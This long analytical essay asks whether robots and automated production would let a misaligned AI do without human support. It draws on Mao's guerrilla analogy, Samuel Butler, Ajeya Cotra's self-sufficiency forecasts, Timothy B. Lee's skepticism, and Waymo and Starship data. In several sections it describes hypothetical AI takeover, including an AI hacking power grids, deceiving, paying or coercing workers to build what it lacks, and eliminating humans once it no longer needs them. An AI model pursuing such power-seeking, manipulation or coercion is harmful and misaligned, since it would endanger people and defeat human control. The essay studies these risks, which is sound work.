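# Whether robots and automation would free an AI from needing human supporters

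## What human supporters supply to a guerrilla force and to an AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on physical machines. People mine the materials for those machines, make the chips, run the power plants, construct the buildings and replace the parts that fail. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI worry that a future system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that it might act against people to reach them. One reassuring reply is that such a system would depend on people, as a guerrilla force depends on the villages around it, and so, like the guerrillas, would have to stay on good terms with the people who support it.

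Robots, automated factories and self-maintaining data centers would weaken this reply if they arrive and are good enough. How much they would weaken it depends on what people supply, and the literature on guerrilla war contains a fairly exact list.

### What villagers gave the guerrillas

The best-known statement comes from Mao Tse-tung, the Chinese Communist leader. His *On Guerrilla Warfare* (1937) set out how lightly armed bands could resist the Japanese army in a vast country that was short of modern equipment and had poor communications. Mao compared the people to water and the troops to the fish that live in it, in reply to the many people who thought such bands could not last long behind enemy lines.

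Mao's comparison of guerrillas to fish comes straight after a code of conduct for soldiers in villages. Under the code, soldiers must not steal from the people, and they must put the door back when they leave a house, roll up the bedding and return what they borrow. Troops who behave badly turn the villagers into enemies and die, like fish on land. So Mao was writing about manners at least as much as about supplies.

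Mao wanted every man and woman from sixteen to forty-five to join a local self-defence unit. These units would bring the fighters food and tea, carry away the wounded on stretchers, stand sentry, gather information about the enemy and arrest traitors. When the enemy swept the district, they would mislead and harass him. New fighters would come from the same villages; Mao saw no profound difference between a farmer and a soldier. This support also helps conceal the fighters, because a band that the locals feed, warn and do not betray is hard to find. Mao does not list concealment as a separate service, although it is what the image of fish and water first brings to mind.

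Mao added that the help had to be voluntary. Earlier youth organizations in several provinces had relied on compulsion, never won the people's confidence and achieved almost nothing. Weapons, however, come mainly from the enemy. A band starts out with old rifles, spears and big swords, and captures the rest.

### The same list for an AI

Where guerrillas need food, an AI needs electricity and the water or air that cools its machines. Its equivalents of the carriers and stretcher-bearers are the technicians who replace failed parts in a data center, and the electricians, builders and plant operators those technicians depend on.

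Just as a guerrilla band grows by recruiting farmers, an AI grows by starting more copies of itself, and each copy needs chips to run on. Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, described the work needed to supply and power those chips in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Someone has to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits with light), construct giant data centers to hold the chips and build new sources of power. The *AI production stack* is all of this, from the mines and materials to the data centers and the transport between them.

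An AI without robots also has to find a person for each job that requires hands, such as plugging in a cable, collecting a parcel or handling laboratory samples. The comparison with guerrillas is probably weakest for information, because an AI with network access can learn a great deal without help from anyone nearby, though not what happens where there is no camera or sensor.

Supporters help conceal a guerrilla force, but an AI needs something closer to permission from them. It may be able to hide what it is doing, but it can hardly hide the data center it runs in, which has a known address and an owner and draws a great deal of power from a grid that somebody else usually manages. The AI keeps running because the owner, the government and the neighbors let it.

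Unlike a guerrilla force's supporters, most of the people who keep AI running are employees, and few are sympathizers. A gas plant operator helps power hospitals, homes and data centers through the same grid, and need not have any opinion about AI. Mao thought forced help was worthless, but most of the world's workers turn up for a wage, without being forced or believing in a cause. Paid help is also harder to withdraw. Villagers can stop bringing rice the same evening, but a plant operator who wanted to cut off an AI's power would have to know which load to cut and would need the backing of an employer or a government. Until someone orders the cutoff, workers will keep doing their jobs for pay.

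Mao's remark about weapons, however, fits an AI rather well. An AI opposed to humanity would take nearly all its supplies from humans, as Mao's guerrillas took their rifles from the enemy. This is easy to miss if one thinks of support only as popular sympathy. *Is AGI An Asymmetric Threat?* (Colwell, 2025), a short essay on a personal blog, applies the theory of war between unequal sides to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at almost all mental work). Colwell imagines an AI that tries to win over a population through propaganda and tailored persuasion, and gains control of power grids by hacking. But a hacked power plant still needs a maintenance crew, and the essay leaves open who would do that work.

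### Two kinds of dependence

Here, a *supporter* is a person who willingly helps an AI and knows they are helping it. A *constituency* is a body of supporters large enough that losing it would cripple the AI. The plant operator is therefore not a supporter, and all the world's plant operators together are not a constituency, even though today's AI could not run without them. Someone who secretly kept a copy of an AI running at home because they believed in its cause would be a supporter, but a handful of such people would be far too few to form a constituency.

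*Material dependence* is the need for human labor, parts, energy or physical action to keep operating. *Political dependence* is the need for people to permit, tolerate or at least not attack what one does. Mao's villagers met both needs, and his comparison of guerrillas to fish in water does not distinguish between them. But one can exist without the other. Rebels with income from elsewhere have sometimes had little need of civilians, and an AI with its own robots and power plants might still be vulnerable to missile attack. Automation directly affects material dependence, but its effect on political dependence is much less obvious.

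### Running, replacing, growing

Material independence comes in degrees. At the lowest level, an AI could keep its existing machines running without people. Automated systems would supply fuel and remove heat, and robots would replace failed parts with stored spares. At the next level, it could also make new spares and replace whole machines as they wore out. This is a different kind of task, because making even one new processor requires most of the production stack. At the highest level, it could do all this with enough spare capacity to grow.

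Cotra groups repair and replacement together as ways of resisting decay, as living bodies do, and treats growth as a further requirement. Repair and replacement are also worth separating, because an AI that could only make repairs would last about as long as its stock of spare parts. Cotra suggests that more copies of the AI could at first run on the same hardware through more efficient software, but once those savings ran out, more copies would require more mines, factories and power plants. If growth continued through several factors of ten, the AIs would have to find new materials and energy whenever the old sources ran out. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, or with geomagnetic storms.

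Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI systems that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The term also covers the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain them.

The test covers what is in place as well as what the software could do. An AI might have the skill to run every power plant through robots, but people might have kept that work for themselves. If those people died, the AI might not build and deploy the robots in time, although Cotra allows that it might improvise. She also expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere, people still do some tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

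The milestone bears directly on the risk of extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. But they would not need to reach it to take power. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could control the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and that they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. An AI's need for human labor might therefore delay extinction without protecting people from other bad outcomes.

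### "They will need us"

The reassuring reply predates the computer. In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter under the name Cellarius. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, which traces the history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, recounts that the writer was Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate who had emigrated to farm sheep and had been reading Darwin.

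Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, predicted that machines would succeed people as the ruling race and that people would do fairly well under them. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on them, just as people are generally kind to the horses, dogs and cattle they depend on. Machines would need people to fuel and repair them, turn worn-out machines into new ones and, above all, help them reproduce. He thought machines would be at least as badly off without people as the people of Britain would be without their animals.

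It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this, since he claims in the same passage that our eating meat has added to the happiness of animals. His argument also holds only while the machines depend on us, which would end once they developed reproductive organs of their own. Butler thought they might, because people stood to profit from supplying them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. In his letter, people and machines depend on each other, and only the machines' dependence looks likely to end.

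In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler no longer required a machine to copy itself whole to count as reproducing. He granted that machines had no more than "the germ of a true reproductive system", but asked whether it might develop as fast as their means of feeding had. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he likened a complicated machine to a city or society, observed that most machines were already made by other machines, and pointed to bees that pollinate flowers and to ant colonies in which only some members breed. This roughly describes a production stack. In the meantime, he thought, people would spend enormous labor on making machines breed better because they believed it paid them, so they would not have to sympathize with the machines. Butler later suspected George Eliot of copying him in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, published seven years after *Erewhon*. Its narrator foresees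 machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", which comes close to the three levels above.

Careful defenses of the argument seem scarce. In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was preparing a survey of responses to the risk from AGI, asked readers online for examples. For his category "They Will Need Us", he had only Butler and the philosopher J. R. Lucas. As one reader objected, Lucas's argument is about whether a machine can equal a human mind and does not show that machines would need people. Sotala was looking for reasons to think that an AI without people would lose something it could not replace. He wanted to keep these separate from the economic claim that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them.

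A writer who had interviewed Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist known for his essay on the technological singularity, reported that Vinge gave two reasons an AI might still need people. The first was that it is very hard to get rid of all dependencies, and the second was that people are a kind of backup, since they would in time rebuild the machines if all of them went away. The backup argument is weak, because a small number of people would be enough for that purpose. The argument about dependencies is stronger, because an AI might rely on people for things that nobody has ever listed, and the gaps would show only once the people were gone.

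Other readers objected that an AI that needs people may still mistreat or kill them. One pointed out that the Blight, the malevolent superintelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, also needed thinking creatures.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviews arguments for doing nothing. AIs' need for humans is not among them, but the paper's answer to the argument from trade also applies to it. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that AIs would keep people as trading partners only if the AIs lacked the will or the opportunity to eliminate them and replace them with better ones. They use an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, which plowed fields, hauled wagons and carried soldiers into battle, but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had spread. Sotala and Yampolskiy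 also argue that an AGI could not speed up its own hardware very quickly while it needed human help to make better hardware, though they thought much of this manufacturing might already be automated by the time AGI arrived.

A later version of the argument uses bees instead of horses. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical in which intelligent bees are afraid of humans. If the bees understood pollination, they would see that people have a reason to look after them, because what they provide is not trivial to replace. Depending on its goals, an AGI might keep or even nurture humans for a similar reason. This is a fair point, but it relies on nobody having built a cheap substitute for bees yet, as people did for horses with the tractor.

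### Three views and four questions

People disagree about how soon machines could replace the human labor behind AI. Cotra and others think AI could probably do without people within about ten years. Others expect people to remain necessary for decades, because the production stack is too large and requires too much skilled manual work for machines to take over quickly. A third group thinks an AI would still need some workers but not their support, since it could pay, deceive or coerce them.

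These views differ on how much of the work behind AI people still do, what robots can do and how long they last, how fast robots could multiply once they help make more robots, and whether an AI that had all its own supplies would still depend on people's tolerance.

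## The view that AI could do without people within about ten years

In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She thought that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems could probably go on living, growing and evolving for centuries. She expected this to sound crazy even to many people who say AGI has already arrived.

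Later that month, in her Planned Obsolescence predictions for 2026, she gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it did arrive by then, the most likely path was that AI systems would get about as good as the best human experts in every field and quickly find better ways to run industrial production. They would then do the physical work with the 10,000 or so humanoid robots that factories were producing, or with other existing machinery.

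Her argument for the longer forecast appears in pieces across several posts and interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Weak cognition, more than weak bodies, keeps today's robots from being useful.
2. AI systems will take over AI research, and the systems that come out of it will learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need.
3. General-purpose robots running on those systems will handle the long tail of tasks, meaning the many odd jobs that are each too rare to justify a special machine.
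4. Firms that cannot get enough chips will have a strong reason to automate chip production and whatever feeds it.
5. Once machines can do the work, the AI industry will put them to it within a couple of years.

Only the claim that AI systems will take over AI research is supported by much measurement. The chip shortage is real, but its consequences are a matter of judgment, as is nearly everything else on the list.

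### Brains or bodies

Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots are not very useful. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots and who expects self-sufficiency to take far longer. She asked whether these robots have bad bodies or bad brains. She leaned toward bad brains, which she thinks were also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful, and the remaining question would be how many more to build.

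In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that runs a podcast, she said that robotics was advancing quickly for the same reasons as the rest of AI, namely large models, a lot of data, and training by imitation. She told Lee about Google DeepMind videos in which robots coped with slight disturbances around them. This is evidence that robots' software is improving, but it doesn't show that better software would be enough for AI to do without people.

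According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, most buyers want current humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can't do much real work. Either poor hands or poor software could explain this, so it doesn't show which is at fault. A better test might be to have a skilled person operate a robot remotely and see how much of a technician's job gets done, since poor software would no longer limit the robot. Cotra grants that the thumbs may lack dexterity, or that the hands may not feel enough. She would like to know whether someone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how to do it at any price.

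### From AI research to physical skill

METR, a research organization where Cotra now works, measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a system completes about half the time. When Cotra made her predictions in January, the best measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours. She guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

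That number is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test has few very long tasks. But of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

Cotra also had a reason to think that progress might soon matter more than one would expect from the numbers. Few year-long jobs are indivisible in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. Most large software projects are made up of pieces that would each take a few weeks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage while others carried out the pieces, and together they could keep a project of almost any size moving. She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project rely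 on a shared understanding of the whole that is never written into the task list. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

Research also takes judgment about which ideas are worth trying, and AI systems are worse at this than at writing code. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research left AI agents to work mostly on their own. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE is software engineering), he estimated that they did between three and twelve months' worth of useful human work on software projects. On an AI research task, which was to improve something already well optimized, they made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and at dividing their effort among them.

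Greenblatt's explanation is that software takes few resources to check. An agent can write a set of tests and keep correcting its program until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. Much AI research takes a lot of resources to check, and physical work usually does too. A robot that misjudges the settings on a chipmaking machine may spoil weeks of production before anyone finds out.

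So automated research within several years is a reasonable extrapolation, although Cotra gave it only a 10% chance for 2026. The next step is harder to support. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, she expects the systems that emerge from automated research to learn new skills, including operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and making semiconductors, with orders of magnitude less data than developers must now provide. She offers no trend line for this, and she has said that current agents lag behind people at learning on the job.

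Video games offer a small test of how fast AI systems learn something unfamiliar. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reports that Anthropic's model Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, which she thinks is close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. She estimates that the child's brain does far more computation in that time, so the model seems to learn more efficiently. However, people have written a great deal about Pokémon, and a model may have absorbed much of it in training. In Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game with less to memorize, agents with software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up. Games are also a limited test because a player can lose repeatedly without breaking anything.

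### Odd jobs, chips and delay

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate with Lee for the magazine Asterisk, asked about the parts of the production stack that nobody thinks of as AI. She said a chip factory might train a system on one very specific process, but thousands of components come from further upstream, where the incentive to automate is weaker. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of this work, and she drew an analogy to the automation of mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic, chess and some kinds of search one at a time, with a special method for each. Then developers trained models on a very broad range of text, and the models became able to code, hold conversations, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time.

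Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Specialized machines took over some of it in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and more in the 1950s. Self-driving cars are an intermediate case, because they can handle a wide range of situations but can only drive. The analogy is good, except that language models could learn from an enormous quantity of text that people had already written for other reasons, and there is no comparable record of how it feels to loosen a seized bolt. Researchers are now starting to train robots by imitation and by trial and error in physical settings, which Cotra thinks is very important. The missing record will matter less if future systems do learn from much less data.

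The argument about incentives begins with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates chips for the leading AI developers. Cotra told Lee that AI companies were already straining TSMC's capacity and that it was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected within a year or two. Lee asked whether workers limited a chip factory's output, since replacing them with machines would save the owner only some salaries if the factory ran no faster. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more factories, including in countries that lack trained staff. Lee agreed that people would push for this, but he suspected that part of the problem was expertise that is hard to write down.

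An incentive is much stronger evidence that firms will try than that they will succeed. The shortage may also slow the research that the rest of the argument relies on. Greenblatt expects growth in AI computing power to start slowing within about three years, because of limits on production or because investors will not keep raising their spending at the same rate. He thought shortages of memory chips might already be an early sign.

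Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread use of a new ability in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, although she calls this an open research problem. AI companies like new technology and already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier were slow to adopt it, an AI company could take over that part of the business. If the last abilities are still several years away, earlier AI systems will have spread through the industry and its suppliers by then, so the last abilities would be added to operations that were already largely automated.

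This describes AI companies and chip designers better than it describes mines or electric utilities, which answer to many more regulators and are not known for experimenting. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised a more general objection in a debate with Cotra, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He argued that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn inside real organizations doing real tasks, which limits how fast they can improve. If he is right, systems would gain some abilities only after they were deployed, and a robot would have to work in a mine for some time before it could mine well. A system that learned from a few examples would get through that period quickly, so here too, a lot depends on how efficiently future systems learn.

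These disagreements rest on two ways of reading history, which Cotra described to 80,000 Hours. People who expect slow change point out that rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for a century or more, even as electricity, radio and computers arrived, and that someone could have predicted explosive growth each time. People who expect fast change point out that growth sped up a great deal over the last 10,000 years. They explain this by a loop in which more people had more ideas, which produced more food, which fed more people. They think AI and robots would restart that loop if they did everything needed to make more AI and robots. Cotra says she is partial to the faster side, which probably affects how long a delay she finds plausible.

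### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

"AI can run the production stack" could mean that machines barely manage it or that people would only get in the way. Cotra separates these cases by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped working.

Her example is farming. Farmers have far more machines than they had in the year 1000, and giving them all up would probably cut yields by well over 90%. But if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because machines and people make each other more productive.

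A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines left alone would produce something, even though they would do terribly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow it down more than removing all the people would. People might still be better at many important tasks, and losing them would reduce output. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Chess is already like this, because a person paired with a computer can draw against another computer by deferring to the machine on every move, but contributes nothing.

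Cotra applies the three stages to two sectors, AI research and AI production, for six milestones in all. Adequacy may be hard to notice, since nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could only just do it. When she wrote the post, she thought AI agents working without people would get stuck and research would stop within weeks, but she said she would not be totally shocked if AI research had already reached adequacy.

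Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency but not the same. If machines working alone made new chips more slowly than the old ones failed, production would be adequate, but the AI population would still die out. Supremacy in production is far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and that taking over the world would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to.

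She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. She expected production to follow, which would mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Redwood Research gives her median dates for parity as early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production. Since adequacy comes before parity, her median for adequacy in production is no later than mid-2032, well within the ten years of her January forecast.

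Other forecasters with similar views differ by a year or two. Greenblatt's medians are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a more demanding version of production parity, which also requires AI to matter more than people in war. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster progress. His median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

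Greenblatt points out that subtracting these dates exaggerates the wait between milestones. Suppose two steps each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five, independently of each other. The median for either step is one year, but both take one year only 36% of the time, so the median for the pair is six years. Subtracting the first step's median from the pair's gives five years for the second step, which usually takes one. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects the actual gap to be around 1.75 years. If Cotra's estimates also allow for a small chance of very long delays, she should expect production parity to follow research parity by less than the two years or so between her dates.

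She told 80,000 Hours about a similar sequence. AI would outdo every human expert at any work that can be done remotely on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. It could then use human labor to build robots, whether it had already taken over or was still under human control. Within a year, or maybe two, those robots would run the chip factories, make the repairs and gather the raw materials. In this account, as Butler had predicted, people do much of the physical work that makes them unnecessary.

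In August 2026 Cotra reviewed ten of her January predictions and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was furthest ahead of her predictions in mathematics, where it had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and answered more than a dozen open research questions. She did not think this required her to raise her probabilities for the extreme milestones by some fixed amount. She had chosen the test tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and people she respected had told her in January that she was too bullish.

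Another reason for caution about what the August results mean for self-sufficiency is that none of the ten tasks needed a robot. They covered games, video, game design, mathematics and logistics. AI was only roughly on schedule in the logistics tasks, which came closest to the physical world, and Cotra thought it was clearly far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. The results make early automation of AI research more likely but barely change the case for her premises about robots. Greenblatt is also unsure about the physical side, and told a reader of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that his picture of an industrial explosion was unstable because not much serious analysis existed.

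### A route without humanoid robots

AI might also become self-sufficient without millions of humanoid robots. Cotra told Lee that this could even happen first. Superintelligent systems in a data center might direct people and robots in laboratory research, which might lead to tiny self-copying machines, partly biological in design. In her January post, she imagined AI eventually running on something like bacteria, which could replicate within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

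Machines like these would make most of the production stack unnecessary, including the quartz mines, the lithography and the odd jobs that require a general-purpose robot. The AI would still depend on people for laboratory work until the research succeeded. Cotra finds it hard to show that this route is very unlikely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known proponents of a sudden version of this view. In Cotra's summary of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), someone abruptly discovers how to build an AI so intelligent that people are like cats, mice or ants in comparison. The AI could then have extreme effects on the physical world almost immediately, with nanotechnology as the standard example. Others expect much the same technology eventually, but only after intermediate stages.

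In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are useful for many things but are the best solution to almost none of them. In their view, human helpers would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment. Like Cotra, they cite chess, and they add that doctors working with an AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. Some people reply that human advice would still be valuable because it is different. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could design AI minds that are far more diverse than humanity and cheaper to run.

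They also object to how people arrive at the hope. In their view, people start with a pleasant outcome, such as a world in which AI keeps humans around, and then look for reasons an AI might want it. They think one should start with what the AI wants and ask how it could get that most efficiently. People would survive by being useful only if keeping them were the best way to satisfy some preference the AI has, and they think almost no preferences meet that condition.

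This argument is persuasive for a system that already has every alternative available. It amounts to an undated prediction that AI will surpass people in every sector. An AI that could imagine a better technician than any human would still need human technicians until it had built the replacement. Chess and diagnosis are also odd examples here, because neither involves much manual work.

Lee doubts the timing more than the possibility. He says engineers can build airplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a real one. Human bodies may be similarly hard to replicate. A cut finger heals, for example, and ordinary manufacturing has no equivalent. Lee thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but it might require a different paradigm that would take decades to develop.

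Cotra draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, since if living things have such advantages, an AI has good reason to copy biology instead of building with steel and plastic. Bacteria prove that self-replicating machines made of common elements are possible, but their existence doesn't show how long it would take to design a new kind that could also run an AI. That depends on how far intelligence can replace experiments. The recent successes in mathematics and software are a poor guide, because in those fields an AI can check its answer without waiting for anything to grow.

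## The view that people will stay necessary for decades

Timothy B. Lee's best guess is that self-sufficient AI is about 50 years away. In his debate with Cotra for Asterisk, he gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving. He said it was hard to put a number on it and that he was relying on a strong intuition from his reporting on robots.

Lee expects the obstacle to be robots' bodies rather than their software. Cotra recalled a tweet in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But a robot that replaced human workers would have to be about as dexterous as a person, and also cheap, reliable and easy to repair, and he doesn't think anyone is close to building one. Once a working prototype exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to put 100 million or a billion affordable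 robots to work.

Most of Lee's 50-year forecast is the time he expects the prototype to take. Someone who thought the prototype was five years away could agree with everything else he says about manufacturing and still forecast 15 to 25 years. Lee is also forecasting complete self-sufficiency, and he thinks AI could run a society through people who followed its instructions a decade or more earlier.

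### Lee's earlier versions

Lee has argued along these lines since 2014, when he wrote a Vox article on why computers would not take over the world. He gave five reasons, according to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014). Two of them reappear in the debate with Cotra.

One of Lee's arguments was that most of the information people need to solve hard problems isn't written down. He imagined a brilliant English speaker locked in a room full of books about Chinese, who would never become fluent without talking to Chinese speakers. Language models have since weakened this example by becoming fluent in Chinese mainly through training on text, although they had far more text than a roomful of books, and much of it was ordinary conversation. His argument is probably stronger for manual work.

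The other was that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Lee granted that robots might someday do this work but thought it unlikely because of "infinite regress". Robots that could build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be extremely complex and would need more robots to service them. Evolution avoided the problem by starting with the cell, a fairly simple unit that copies itself, and engineers had nothing like it.

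The regress of robots needing other robots to repair them stops as soon as robots of one kind can repair each other, as surgeons can operate on other surgeons. But the problem is still complex, and in the debate Lee made a more modest point about repair bills. Nobody will buy a robot if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory.

In 2023 Lee returned to the subject in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that few if any robots were agile enough for jobs such as fixing overhead power lines and underground fiber-optic cables, driving delivery trucks and replacing failed servers. He concluded that people should avoid putting AI in control of weapons and key infrastructure, rather than try to stop anyone from creating a hostile AI. In the comments he conceded that people might lack the foresight and discipline to do this.

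One reader wanted to go further and ban robots that could do the physical work only people can do now, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another thought it would be enough to require a human operator on site. Someone replied that this would be hard to enforce, because it is easier to see whether a robot has human-level dexterity than whether it has a wireless connection. A ban would be expensive, and all of these readers assumed that people would have to resist strong commercial pressure to keep their place in the physical world. Lee was less worried about this in the 2014 article.

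TechRadar has since reported that China's State Grid set aside 6.8 billion yuan, about $1 billion, for some 8,500 robots to work on the power grid. About 5,000 of them are robot dogs that will inspect substations and transmission lines, including in mountains. The others are humanoid and two-armed machines for riskier jobs, such as maintaining the ultra-high-voltage grid. The spending doesn't show that robots can repair power lines, and most of these machines will only inspect equipment. But if the two-armed robots do well, power lines will no longer work as Lee's example.

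### Delivery robots and robotaxis

Lee's intuition comes from particular machines. About six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour and bring people lunch. They worked well and seemed useful, and Lee wrote that such robots looked about to be everywhere.

The robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why. As far as he knows, the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that the margins were thin.

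Starship has grown considerably since then, by its own account. According to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), it had made 10 million deliveries by April 2026 and had more than 3,000 robots at around 300 locations in eight countries. Its published running totals imply that yearly deliveries rose from about 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.5 million in 2025. But in June Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would wind down its service on American campuses, the kind Lee had visited, and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery and hot-food delivery in cities. It said that its robots already made about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland, and that each grocery delivery cost $3 to $4 less than with a courier.

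If the claims are roughly right, the robots did catch on, but late and in a different market from the one where they first worked. Starship started on campuses in 2018, so the delay was less than ten years, which alone doesn't support an estimate of 50 years. But carrying a bag along a sidewalk is one of the easiest jobs for a robot, and 3,000 robots is a tiny fleet.

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is Lee's example of slow software. Ten years ago, he said, its cars handled 99% of cases correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, which would mean a hundredth as many mistakes. Reaching 99.99% took years, and nobody had been able to predict how many. Lee thinks Waymo now basically has working technology but will still need years to build enough cars and get enough permits for most taxis to be driverless.

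Waymo's growth in early 2026 seemed at first to count against his argument. In February, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In March it reached 500,000, twice the figure of the previous April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

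The public number then stopped rising, and in mid-November a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million". The forecasting site FutureSearch thinks the real figure was probably between 550,000 and 700,000, because the fleet and its mileage had kept growing, but it considers a million by the end of the year highly improbable. California publishes more exact data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than the peak in April.

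Unusual situations caused much of the trouble. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. It also stopped using freeways that month, after several cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the problem. According to the recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software sometimes failed to recognize the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

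Waymo's driverless cars returned to freeways at the end of July. On November 5, three of them drove into a construction zone again, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on November 11. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them. The department pointed out that the November incidents happened after Waymo took corrective action over the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had known about this rare case and worked on it for months, and its cars still drove into a construction zone.

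None of this means the cars are unsafe overall. Hubbard found that reported collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters, even though the cars drove 18% more miles.

It is also unclear how much these failures would matter to an AI without people. In Cotra's test case, where a plague has killed everyone, there are no school buses, no road crews to endanger and no department to impose a ban. But streets would still flood. Power cuts, which have also stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco, would be more serious with nobody to restore the supply. Waymo's record is better evidence of how long automation takes while people are still here and insist on safety. Cotra's forecast depends on most of the automation happening under those conditions.

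### Why the last one percent may stay with people

Waymo's cars also get help from people. In the third quarter, its remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard found the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter, so requests for help grew along with the mileage.

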